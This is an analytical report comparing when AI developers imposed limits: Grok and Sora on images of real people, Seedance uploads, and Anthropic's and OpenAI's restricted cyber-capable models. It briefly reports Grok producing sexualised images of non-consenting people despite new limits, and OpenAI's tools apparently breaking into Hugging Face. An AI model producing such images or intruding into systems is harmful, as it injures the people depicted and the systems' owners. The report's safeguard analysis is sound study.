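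Both companies allowed users to upload photographs of real adults, so that permission cannot explain the difference in scale. xAI had much weaker checks on what users did with the photographs, and X put the editing tool next to millions of other people's pictures and published the results. ChatGPT shows a picture only to the user who asked for it, which makes casual public humiliation harder but also hides abuse from anyone trying to count it. Some of the apparent gap between Grok and ChatGPT may therefore exist only because outsiders could see more of Grok's output.

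On 9 January 2026 X restricted Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. This made users easier to trace, but anyone who paid could still use the tools. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

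Government pressure and public anger led xAI to add these limits within about three weeks. Competition had not led it to do so earlier, even though its larger rivals had stricter rules. The new limits were unreliable. When Reuters reporters tried Grok again soon afterwards with photographs of themselves and one another, it made sexualised pictures in response to 45 of their first 55 requests, often after they had told it that the person in the photograph did not consent.

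## What happens when a limit comes after launch? Real people in video generators

xAI restricted what Grok could do to photographs of real people only after a public scandal. OpenAI worked in the opposite order with Sora, its video generator, launching it with a limit on uploads of real people and relaxing the limit later. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, opened its Seedance 2.0 generator to testers in February 2026 without such a limit and added one two days later. Both products could turn a photograph of someone into a video of that person.

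### Sora's limit at launch

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and began offering it to ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December, as it announced in *Sora is here* (2024). Users could start a video from a written description, a picture or another video. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) identified starting from a picture or video of a real person as especially open to abuse. OpenAI allowed only some users to do this, promised to monitor them closely, and barred uploads showing anyone under 18. Artists with early access had called the feature a powerful creative tool, and OpenAI said it would adjust its approach as it learned from the trial.

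OpenAI's outside testers, working in nine countries, had made more than 15,000 images and videos since September. They had found that people could turn harmless uploads into erotic, violent or deceptive videos. Some testers also uploaded their most worrying result as the starting point for something worse, which no single request would have produced. OpenAI responded by checking uploads more strictly than written requests, especially uploads that showed people.

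OpenAI built a classifier to enforce the rule on minors. It missed 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children and mistook 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults for pictures of children. Its most common mistake was treating drawings of children as real, which it did with 323 of 1,050. The rule therefore inconvenienced animators more than adults who wanted to use their own photographs.

ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* reported that heavy demand at launch led OpenAI to temporarily stop creating accounts. But a shortage of computing power explains neither Sora's limit on depicting people nor GPT-4's limit on faces.

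### Sora 2 and the licensed likeness

OpenAI withheld more when it launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company blocked all video uploads and any picture containing a realistic person. It also refused written requests for videos of public figures.

In place of uploads, OpenAI let people license their faces and voices through a feature called cameo, later renamed characters. Users had to follow a series of instructions to prove who they were, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). They then chose who could put them in videos. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI said users could see every video they appeared in, including other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete a video or withdraw permission.

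This is a strong safeguard because the person in the video, who bears the risk, decides whether to give permission and can check the results. But people who give general permission can end up in videos they never imagined, such as the fetish videos Public Citizen complained about. By March 2026 OpenAI had added an optional stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance.

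OpenAI tested its checks on finished videos with hostile prompts. The checks stopped 98.4% of sexual videos that used someone's likeness and 96.0% of those that didn't. They were also less likely to block harmless videos with a likeness than harmless videos without one, so the higher rate for sexual videos with a likeness did not come simply from blocking more. OpenAI published no comparable figure for videos that humiliate someone without nudity or violence.

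The limit also applied outside OpenAI's app. On 7 October the design service Flora told customers in *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025) that OpenAI's API rejected pictures with human faces and would not generate real people.

Some of Sora 2's limits also came after launch. In its first days, users made videos of copyrighted characters, including SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform. Eight days after launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that users were struggling to make anything without getting an error message. OpenAI restricted videos of Martin Luther King Jr. later still, while loosening other rules. On 30 October, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Sora App Adds Character Cameos and Video Stitching Tools* (2025), OpenAI began letting users upload videos to create reusable characters, 30 days after blocking all video uploads.

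### Photographs of other people

OpenAI eventually let Sora users upload photographs of their family and friends. The permission appears in OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026), which gives no starting date, but not in the safety note from the September launch. BestHub's *Sora Now Allows Real‑Person Photo Uploads for Video Generation*, an undated post on a developers' blog, describes the change as happening the week the post was written, after the release of Seedance 2.0. If the post is right, OpenAI relaxed the limit between 7 February and 23 March, 130 to 174 days after launching Sora 2.

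Users first had to formally declare that they had the right to upload the picture and that everyone in it had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to the resulting videos than to those made with characters, and added a watermark whenever someone shared one. When the blogger tried the feature, only a small fraction of uploads got through.

OpenAI had also relaxed its rule on children. In December 2024 it rejected any upload that showed a minor, but in March 2026 it accepted pictures of children under stricter rules about what users could make from them. Parents could then animate a family photograph, but OpenAI had to rely on an adult's declaration about a child who could not meaningfully consent.

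### What an attestation can verify

An attestation proves only that a user made a claim, so a man who wanted to harass his former partner could lie. OpenAI could not tell from a ticked box who was in the photograph, whether anyone had asked that person, or whether they knew what the video would show.

She would also have been less likely to find out than if he had used her Sora character. Sora showed a character's owner every draft that used it, but a photograph isn't linked to an account, and OpenAI described no way of notifying the people in a photograph. She could report a video she had seen, but not one he had sent privately to her colleagues.

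The declaration might still make a careless user ask permission, and someone who had made it would find it harder to plead ignorance when OpenAI closed the account. It also moved some of the blame from OpenAI to the user, which helped the company whether or not it protected anyone. For photographs, OpenAI accepted the word of the person who wanted the video, although in 2024 it had asked for proof that the speaker was knowingly taking part in voice cloning.

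OpenAI was right to combine this weak proof of consent with stricter content rules, which can stop a sexual video even if the user has lied. As with still pictures, the rules help less against a plausible fake, such as a video of someone drunk at work. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* pointed out that OpenAI's note contained no outside evaluation of the safeguards.

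### Sora closes

On 24 March, a day after publishing the note, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a great deal of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. OpenAI said the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. It did not cite misuse of people's likenesses.

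Sora's daily users had also fallen from about 1 million to under 500,000, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The same article puts the cost of running Sora at an estimated $1 million a day, which is more than $2 per user. Strict limits may have driven some people away and others probably got bored, but OpenAI has not published anything that would show how many left for each reason.

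The app and website closed on 26 April and the API was due to follow on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. App users therefore had between 34 and 78 days to animate photographs of other people. OpenAI released no figures on abuse from those weeks, so there is no way to know whether the attestation worked or whether OpenAI would have had to bring back the block. One civil society critic, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argued that Sora had accustomed people to doubting what they see, and that the consequences would continue after the app was gone.

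### One photograph and a familiar voice

ByteDance opened a trial version of Seedance 2.0 on Jimeng, its Chinese app for making images and videos, on Saturday 7 February 2026. On Monday Pan Tianhong, a popular video maker who founded the media company MediaStorm, posted a test he called "terrifying". He gave the model a photograph of himself. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported that the model produced speech almost identical to his real voice, although he had supplied no recording. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reported that it also recreated his office and showed him from behind.

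Neither report explains how a photograph could have been enough to reproduce Pan's voice. His face and voice appear together in many online videos, so the model may have learned to link them in training, but ByteDance has not disclosed its training data. If this guess is right, the model might not have reproduced the voice of someone who had never appeared online, though it could still have made a convincing video of that person's face.

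On the same day, Jimeng's operators announced that users could no longer supply realistic photographs or videos of people as references. ByteDance also added a live check to Jimeng and Doubao, its chatbot app, so users had to record their own face and voice before creating a digital version of themselves. These restrictions were already in place when Seedance 2.0 officially launched on 12 February.

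### A separate dispute with Hollywood

The copyright dispute began after ByteDance had restricted uploads. On launch day, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, accused ByteDance of using protected works on a large scale. A video with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt had angered the studios, and Disney and Paramount sent ByteDance legal letters, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026).

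The two disputes overlap because a fake video of a film star can upset both the actor and the studio. On 15 February an executive at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, announced that Seedance would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces and protected characters. This went further than the 9 February limit, which covered only what users uploaded. A month later ByteDance paused the model's release outside China. Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) attributed the pause to copyright, not to Pan's test.

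ByteDance responded to the studios more slowly than it had to Pan. In August it was still adding safeguards because of the dispute, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). That month *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, reported a study in which the next version of Seedance blocked deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt. The studios' demands were harder to meet than the February limit on uploads, which only required ByteDance to detect whether a picture showed a realistic person. To satisfy the studios, it had to recognise thousands of particular characters and actors, including in videos made from a written description alone.

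### Whether the Seedance limit still holds

ByteDance has replaced the block on uploads with a requirement that the person shown prove their identity. The clearest evidence comes from companies that resell access to the model. On 2 July 2026, 143 days after the block, the reseller APIYI announced in *Seedance 2.0 Asset Library is open* (2026) that customers could use real people through its API once those people passed a face check.

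In China, the performer scans a code with a phone and logs in to an account with Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business. The performer then completes a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Later uploads must match that face. APIYI told customers in August that the rule also covered Seedance 2.5, and that they could not avoid it by registering a real person as an invented one.

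The limit is similar abroad. CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing app, blocked pictures with real faces when it began offering Seedance to paying users in many countries that spring. According to ComfyUI's *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, users of ComfyUI, a tool for building image and video workflows, can include a real person after a single check. The system then compares the face in each new photograph with the verified one and accepts the photograph automatically if they match.

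| | Photographs of real people | Evidence of consent |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | Some users only; no minors | User's responsibility under the rules |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Blocked; people could license their own likeness | Identity check on the person shown |
| Sora 2, by 23 March 2026 | Allowed, with stricter rules for children | Uploader's declaration |
| Seedance 2.0, 7–9 February 2026 | Allowed | None reported |
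| Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, August 2026 | Allowed for verified people | Live check on the person shown |

ByteDance therefore went from requiring no proof of participation to requiring stronger proof than OpenAI did for photographs. A liveness check would stop the man with an old picture of his former partner, unless he could persuade her to take part. But passing the check does not show that a person knows what the videos will contain.

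Some Chinese platforms address that problem with a contract. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) describes services where people verify their identity, set a price for their likeness and choose the kinds of video in which it may appear. An ordinary person might earn about 100 yuan ($15) for one short video. A 25-year-old woman decided against signing up because she worried about security.

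### How fast each company acted

ByteDance blocked the uploads within two days of opening the trial, on the same day as Pan's video. Any developer that runs a model on its own servers can act this quickly if it is willing to block a whole kind of upload. But ByteDance had an unusually clear warning, because Pan was famous, he had tested the model on himself, and his video soon had millions of views. A schoolgirl whose classmates had made a video of her would probably have waited much longer for a response. xAI took about three weeks to restrict Grok, despite far more abuse.

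The block also could not undo what people had already made, so someone who had downloaded a fake video on Sunday still had it on Tuesday. The gap lasted only two days, and neither news report mentions anyone harmed by such a video, but OpenAI avoided even this exposure for most users by setting its limit at launch.

OpenAI's caution also blocked harmless uses. For at least 14 months after Sora's launch, most users could not upload photographs of people, so they could not animate a picture of a grandparent, even one who would have been delighted. Sora 2's characters helped people who were willing to install an app and record themselves, but not someone who wanted to animate a photograph of a relative who had died.

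### Leaks through other services

A limit protects few people if the same model is available elsewhere without it. The Batch noted in spring 2026 that it was unclear whether CapCut's safeguards also applied when people used Seedance through other companies. This matters more as more companies offer the model. Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026) shows that by July customers could use Seedance inside Firefly, Adobe's tool for generating images and video.

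A reseller can leave out a face check that runs only in ByteDance's own app, but a check on the servers that host the model applies to every reseller's customers. OpenAI's API rejected faces for Flora's customers, and instructions from APIYI, a reseller, suggest that ByteDance now checks faces centrally as well. However, those instructions are not a test, and nobody has published a comparison of how all the services that offer Seedance handle the same forbidden photograph.

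### Taking away a feature people already use

ByteDance withdrew its feature before many people could come to depend on it, and withdrawing it later would have been harder. A creator called Tang told Sixth Tone that Seedance 2.0 cut the time she needed to make a minute of video from three or four days to about half a day. Someone who had reorganised a business around videos of real actors by June would have had much more to lose from a sudden block then than in February.

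The live check also let professional customers use real people in their videos again, since a studio can easily ask an actor to scan a code. The restriction has not kept Seedance out of film and television. DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕* reported in November that Chinese television dramas were using it, and that ByteDance had just opened a higher-resolution version to all API customers after a trial with 20 leading studios and directors. The restriction most affected ordinary users who wanted to animate somebody else's photograph, with or without permission.

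Sora 2's users complained when OpenAI tightened its rules after a week. They were mostly angry about copyrighted characters, but their reaction shows why a company might hesitate to withdraw something popular. A developer that starts with a limit avoids this backlash but faces pressure from customers who want what a rival allows. The BestHub post explained OpenAI's change on photographs as a response to Seedance. That explanation is doubtful for this feature, because ByteDance had already blocked unverified photographs on 9 February. OpenAI may still have wanted to make Sora more attractive in general.

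### Why two cases cannot settle the order

Neither company consistently set limits first or launched first. OpenAI added limits on characters and historical figures after launching Sora 2. ByteDance added its limit after the trial began but before the official launch. An advocate of staged release could fairly count Seedance as a success, because a small release exposed a problem that the company fixed before the full one.

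The two companies differed in more than the order of launch and limit. They worked under different laws, their models differed in ability, and ByteDance had a large video-editing business to support while OpenAI was running short of chips. Sora's closure removed the most useful part of the comparison, the months after OpenAI relaxed its limit. Seedance became well known because a celebrity noticed the problem. The comparison would miss any generator whose makers never added a limit because nobody famous complained, so it makes late limits look quicker than they usually are.

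Better evidence would be the number of complaints from people shown without their consent per video made from photographs, before and after each change. Neither OpenAI nor ByteDance has published this rate. A developer could also introduce the same feature with a live check in some countries and an attestation in others, then compare the complaints, but people in the countries with only an attestation might be less protected.

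## Does a short delay help when the stakes are higher? Claude Mythos and cyber capability

ByteDance restricted Seedance after a famous user tested it on himself. A developer whose model can break into computers can't safely wait for a user to show the danger, because one flaw in widely used software may expose millions of people before anyone repairs it. In April 2026, Anthropic had such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and decided not to sell it to the public.

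Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both before the announcement.

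Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that build or maintain important software. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally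 set off an alarm. The test therefore shows that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly protected network, but not that it could take over a well-defended one.

### The condition for release

Anthropic wanted everyone to be able to use models of this class eventually. It first had to develop safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less capable Opus model. Anthropic wanted to learn how well the safeguards worked, whereas OpenAI had released small versions of GPT-2 partly to learn what people might do with the large one. Testing safeguards on a weaker model is sensible, though attackers have more reason to try hard to get past them once they protect a stronger one.

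On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. It repeated this on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), while inviting about 150 more organisations to join. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards robust enough.

Anthropic may have finished the work that week. It later said it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. But its 2 June statement also described a harder goal, which was to make safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse of hacking skills that defenders also need. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but not precise. They passed most cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could release its new model without releasing the hacking ability that had worried it.

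The public therefore waited 63 days for a model of this class, but in December it still could not use the model's full hacking ability. Dario Amodei claims that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, which must include time before the announcement, when outsiders could not see that it was being held back.

### What different users received

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so a programmer who asked Fable 5 to redesign a website got essentially the same help as a Mythos 5 user. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, which Anthropic considered far better than a refusal.

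Anthropic also began keeping all customers' traffic with these models for 30 days, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It said it would not use the data for training. Subscribers faced another limit because Anthropic expected more demand than it could serve. It planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for it separately.

A security team in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The team could ask the model to find a flaw in their own software and show how an attacker might exploit it. They did not get unrestricted help with biology, for which Anthropic planned a separate programme.

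A biologist working on gene therapy was worse off. Some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. Anthropic had found that Mythos-class models were better than specialised models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. People could misuse the same skill to design dangerous viruses, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The biologist got a weaker answer and had to hope for one of the few places in the planned programme.

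Many of these wrongful blocks were deliberate. Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to stop requests that it knew were probably harmless. This created what it called a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. A wider margin also stops more honest users. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is an average across all customers, but a biologist might trigger the safeguard in every session.

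| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 for flagged requests | Fable 5.2, with Opus 4.8 for flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology |
| Vetted defender | Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing | Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme |
| Wrongly blocked security researcher | Opus 4.8's answer; wider access to Mythos 5 planned | Opus 4.8's answer; can apply for Mythos 5.2 |
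| Wrongly blocked biologist | Opus 4.8's answer; small access programme planned | Opus 5's answer; can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

### From Fable 5 to version 5.2

The government order of 12 June cut off access for defenders as well as the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users covered even Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had invited organisations from more than 15 countries into Project Glasswing, and it could no longer give Mythos 5 to any of them. On 26 June, five days before the public got Fable 5 back, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, but the remaining partners waited longer.

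In its statement on the order, Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly every new model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Afterwards, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under their proposal, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, that jailbreak would score low on the first of these.

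Anthropic later narrowed its biology safeguards and said this substantially reduced false alarms. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three access tiers, open to applications from security teams, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again shared the same underlying model.

The safeguards now hinder users very little on some work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific tasks, and attributes the gap to the safeguards. The safeguards are a much greater hindrance to someone whose whole job is security research.

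Keeping the hacking ability restricted also became more complicated as cheaper models improved. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6% on one cybersecurity test and 81.3% on another, compared with 61.7% and 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. A company that withholds an ability therefore can't restrict only its largest model. Anthropic now also asks security teams to apply for the advanced cyber abilities of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5. This is probably also why flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 rather than a newer Opus model.

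### Finding flaws and repairing them

Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, in the first 45 days, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of these, plus 1,600 less serious bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

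Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical.

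Repairs took much longer, averaging two weeks for a serious flaw. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and they had repaired 75. That is 14% of the flaws reported and about 2% of the 3,900 that probably existed. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

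These figures understate what the delay achieved. Researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and many repairs were still in progress. Anthropic may also have missed repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. Large companies acted faster because they controlled their own code. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many repairs as usual into one release. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and installation can take months.

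Some of this work didn't need the withheld model. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic attributed the difference between this figure and the 75 open-source repairs mainly to who was making the repairs. A longer delay would have given open-source maintainers more time, but it wouldn't have increased their number.

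The delay therefore helped most where a partner had engineers ready to fix its own products. It helped less with open-source software that many of the same companies depend on. Anthropic recognised the problem and started to shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them. But it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the best tools, and by June it had invited about 200 organisations.

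### How soon another company caught up

Anthropic had predicted that another company would release a model with similar cyber abilities in 6 to 18 months, but OpenAI did so in less than one month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

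The gap was a little wider in later tests. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, equally capable models would show a difference that large by chance more than a third of the time. The newer Mythos Preview may still have been ahead, because it was also the first model to complete a second, harder simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

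The institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks an AI could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Both models then exceeded that trend. If progress continues at even the February rate, a developer that withholds a model for nine weeks gives up much of any technical lead it had.

OpenAI's progress still did not give everyone unrestricted help with hacking, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public GPT-5.5 and offered looser versions only to people it had vetted. OpenAI had also withheld voice cloning, but some of its rivals sold that ability with hardly any checks. With hacking, the two leading companies both restricted the ability, so Anthropic's limit remained useful after the company had lost most of its lead.

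Government pressure, as well as safeguards, seems to have affected who got Mythos. Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to widen access. Anthropic widened access in June, after weeks of talks with the government. Outsiders can't tell how much earlier it might have done so without that pressure.

### Doubters and supporters

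In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the prominent security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and thought it was a big problem that Anthropic published so few details.

He was right about the repairs, at least in open-source software. His claim about other models is harder to assess. Anthropic acknowledged that generally available models could already find many flaws, and Mozilla compared two different versions of Firefox, so the model may not explain the whole increase. The AI Security Institute's tests show that Mythos has an advantage over earlier models, but more in carrying out attacks than in finding flaws in real software. One of Schneier's readers replied that Schneier couldn't rule out that Mythos was better without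 the unpublished data he wanted.

Anthropic had good reason to withhold details, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. For many flaws it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had written the document by April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing discoveries afterwards, but until the document is published, the hash doesn't help anyone judge how serious the flaws are.

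Anthropic also stood to benefit commercially from being known for the most powerful model. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* noted that the company had filed confidentially to go public shortly before the June expansion, after raising $65 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Some of its launch partners were also potential customers, who would pay for Mythos Preview once their free use ran out. But Anthropic gave up nine weeks of public sales of its best model. A company interested only in publicity could have announced the discoveries and started selling the model on the same day.

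Supporters pointed out that the decision was unusual. In the Forbes article *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) described a consequential breakthrough and a break with how companies had released their leading models. He wrote the day after the announcement, before anyone could know how many flaws the partners would repair. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had published 244 pages about the model's abilities, its first such document for a model it was not selling. Outsiders therefore knew much more about Mythos than about many products on sale. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, the sizes of Mythos and Fable 5 remained secret, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was withholding a larger model, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, or a better-trained one.

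### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI preferred to vet many individual defenders instead of choosing a few organisations. It began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams a week after the Mythos announcement. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted clear criteria, such as proof of identity, and planned to automate more of the checks.

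This suits an independent researcher. But proof of identity doesn't prove good intentions, so OpenAI requires further checks for the strongest abilities. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders met fewer refusals when they reviewed code, analysed malicious software or checked that a repair worked. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised test attacks. OpenAI meant that version to refuse fewer requests, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

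A place in the programme did not guarantee much help with the most sensitive work. In August OpenAI divided access into two new tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of the advanced requests in a test, compared with 2% for the version for Blue members and 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommended Blue for most defenders, whose usual tasks include reviewing code and responding to attacks, so the test may not reflect much of their daily work. Axios described the Blue version as lacking the safeguards around the model, so its refusals suggest that OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse.

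OpenAI then said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that a stronger model, Astra, had reached the highest level of danger in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. OpenAI reported that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on its own. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

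This delay lasted 27 days from the first warning, less than half as long as the delay for Mythos. Even so, TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that other users were frustrated that vetted Daybreak participants got the model first, and that Sam Altman apologised and promised wider access soon.

Users whom Astra's safeguards stop by mistake could lose more than Fable 5's users did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that a false alarm might interrupt long tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT might ask the user to review the action, but a task running through the API would stop. With Anthropic's method, the user at least gets an answer from another model, although companies that use Fable 5.2 through its API have to set this up themselves.

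Neither company's customer vetting covers accidents with its own systems. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was still investigating how its tools had broken into Hugging Face in July, the attack in which commercial models then refused to help the defenders. If OpenAI itself was running the agents involved, limits on which customers may use a model would not have stopped them.

### Removing the knowledge before publication

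Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. It intended to publish the model's weights, so it could not rely on vetting or on classifiers running on its own servers. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reported that removing the material reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

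The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, keeping 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained, or about five-sixths. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, since a model that understands code well can work out some weaknesses without having studied attacks. A developer can't remove that skill without making the model less useful for ordinary programming.

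Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The weights came out 211 days after the Mythos announcement. The reported score doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro was as capable as Mythos Preview, but anyone with suitable computers could now run a strong hacking model without any company monitoring its use.

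### What each developer can still change

Anthropic can tighten or loosen the limit on Fable without retraining the model. It shut off all access within hours in June, added a stricter classifier two weeks later and then loosened its biology safeguards. It can also remove a partner's access to Mythos. But it can't take back output the model has already produced, so a dishonest partner that lost access would still have any list of unrepaired flaws it had obtained.

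OpenAI's limits are about as reversible. The company can close an account, move someone to another tier or withdraw a cyber model. Changing how often a model refuses requests takes longer, because OpenAI has to retrain it.

Moonshot can't further limit the hacking ability of copies that people have already downloaded, even if what remains proves more dangerous than the company expected. It could delay the release only until 4 November, whereas Anthropic can still withdraw Fable 5.2 if an attacker finds a serious way to misuse it.
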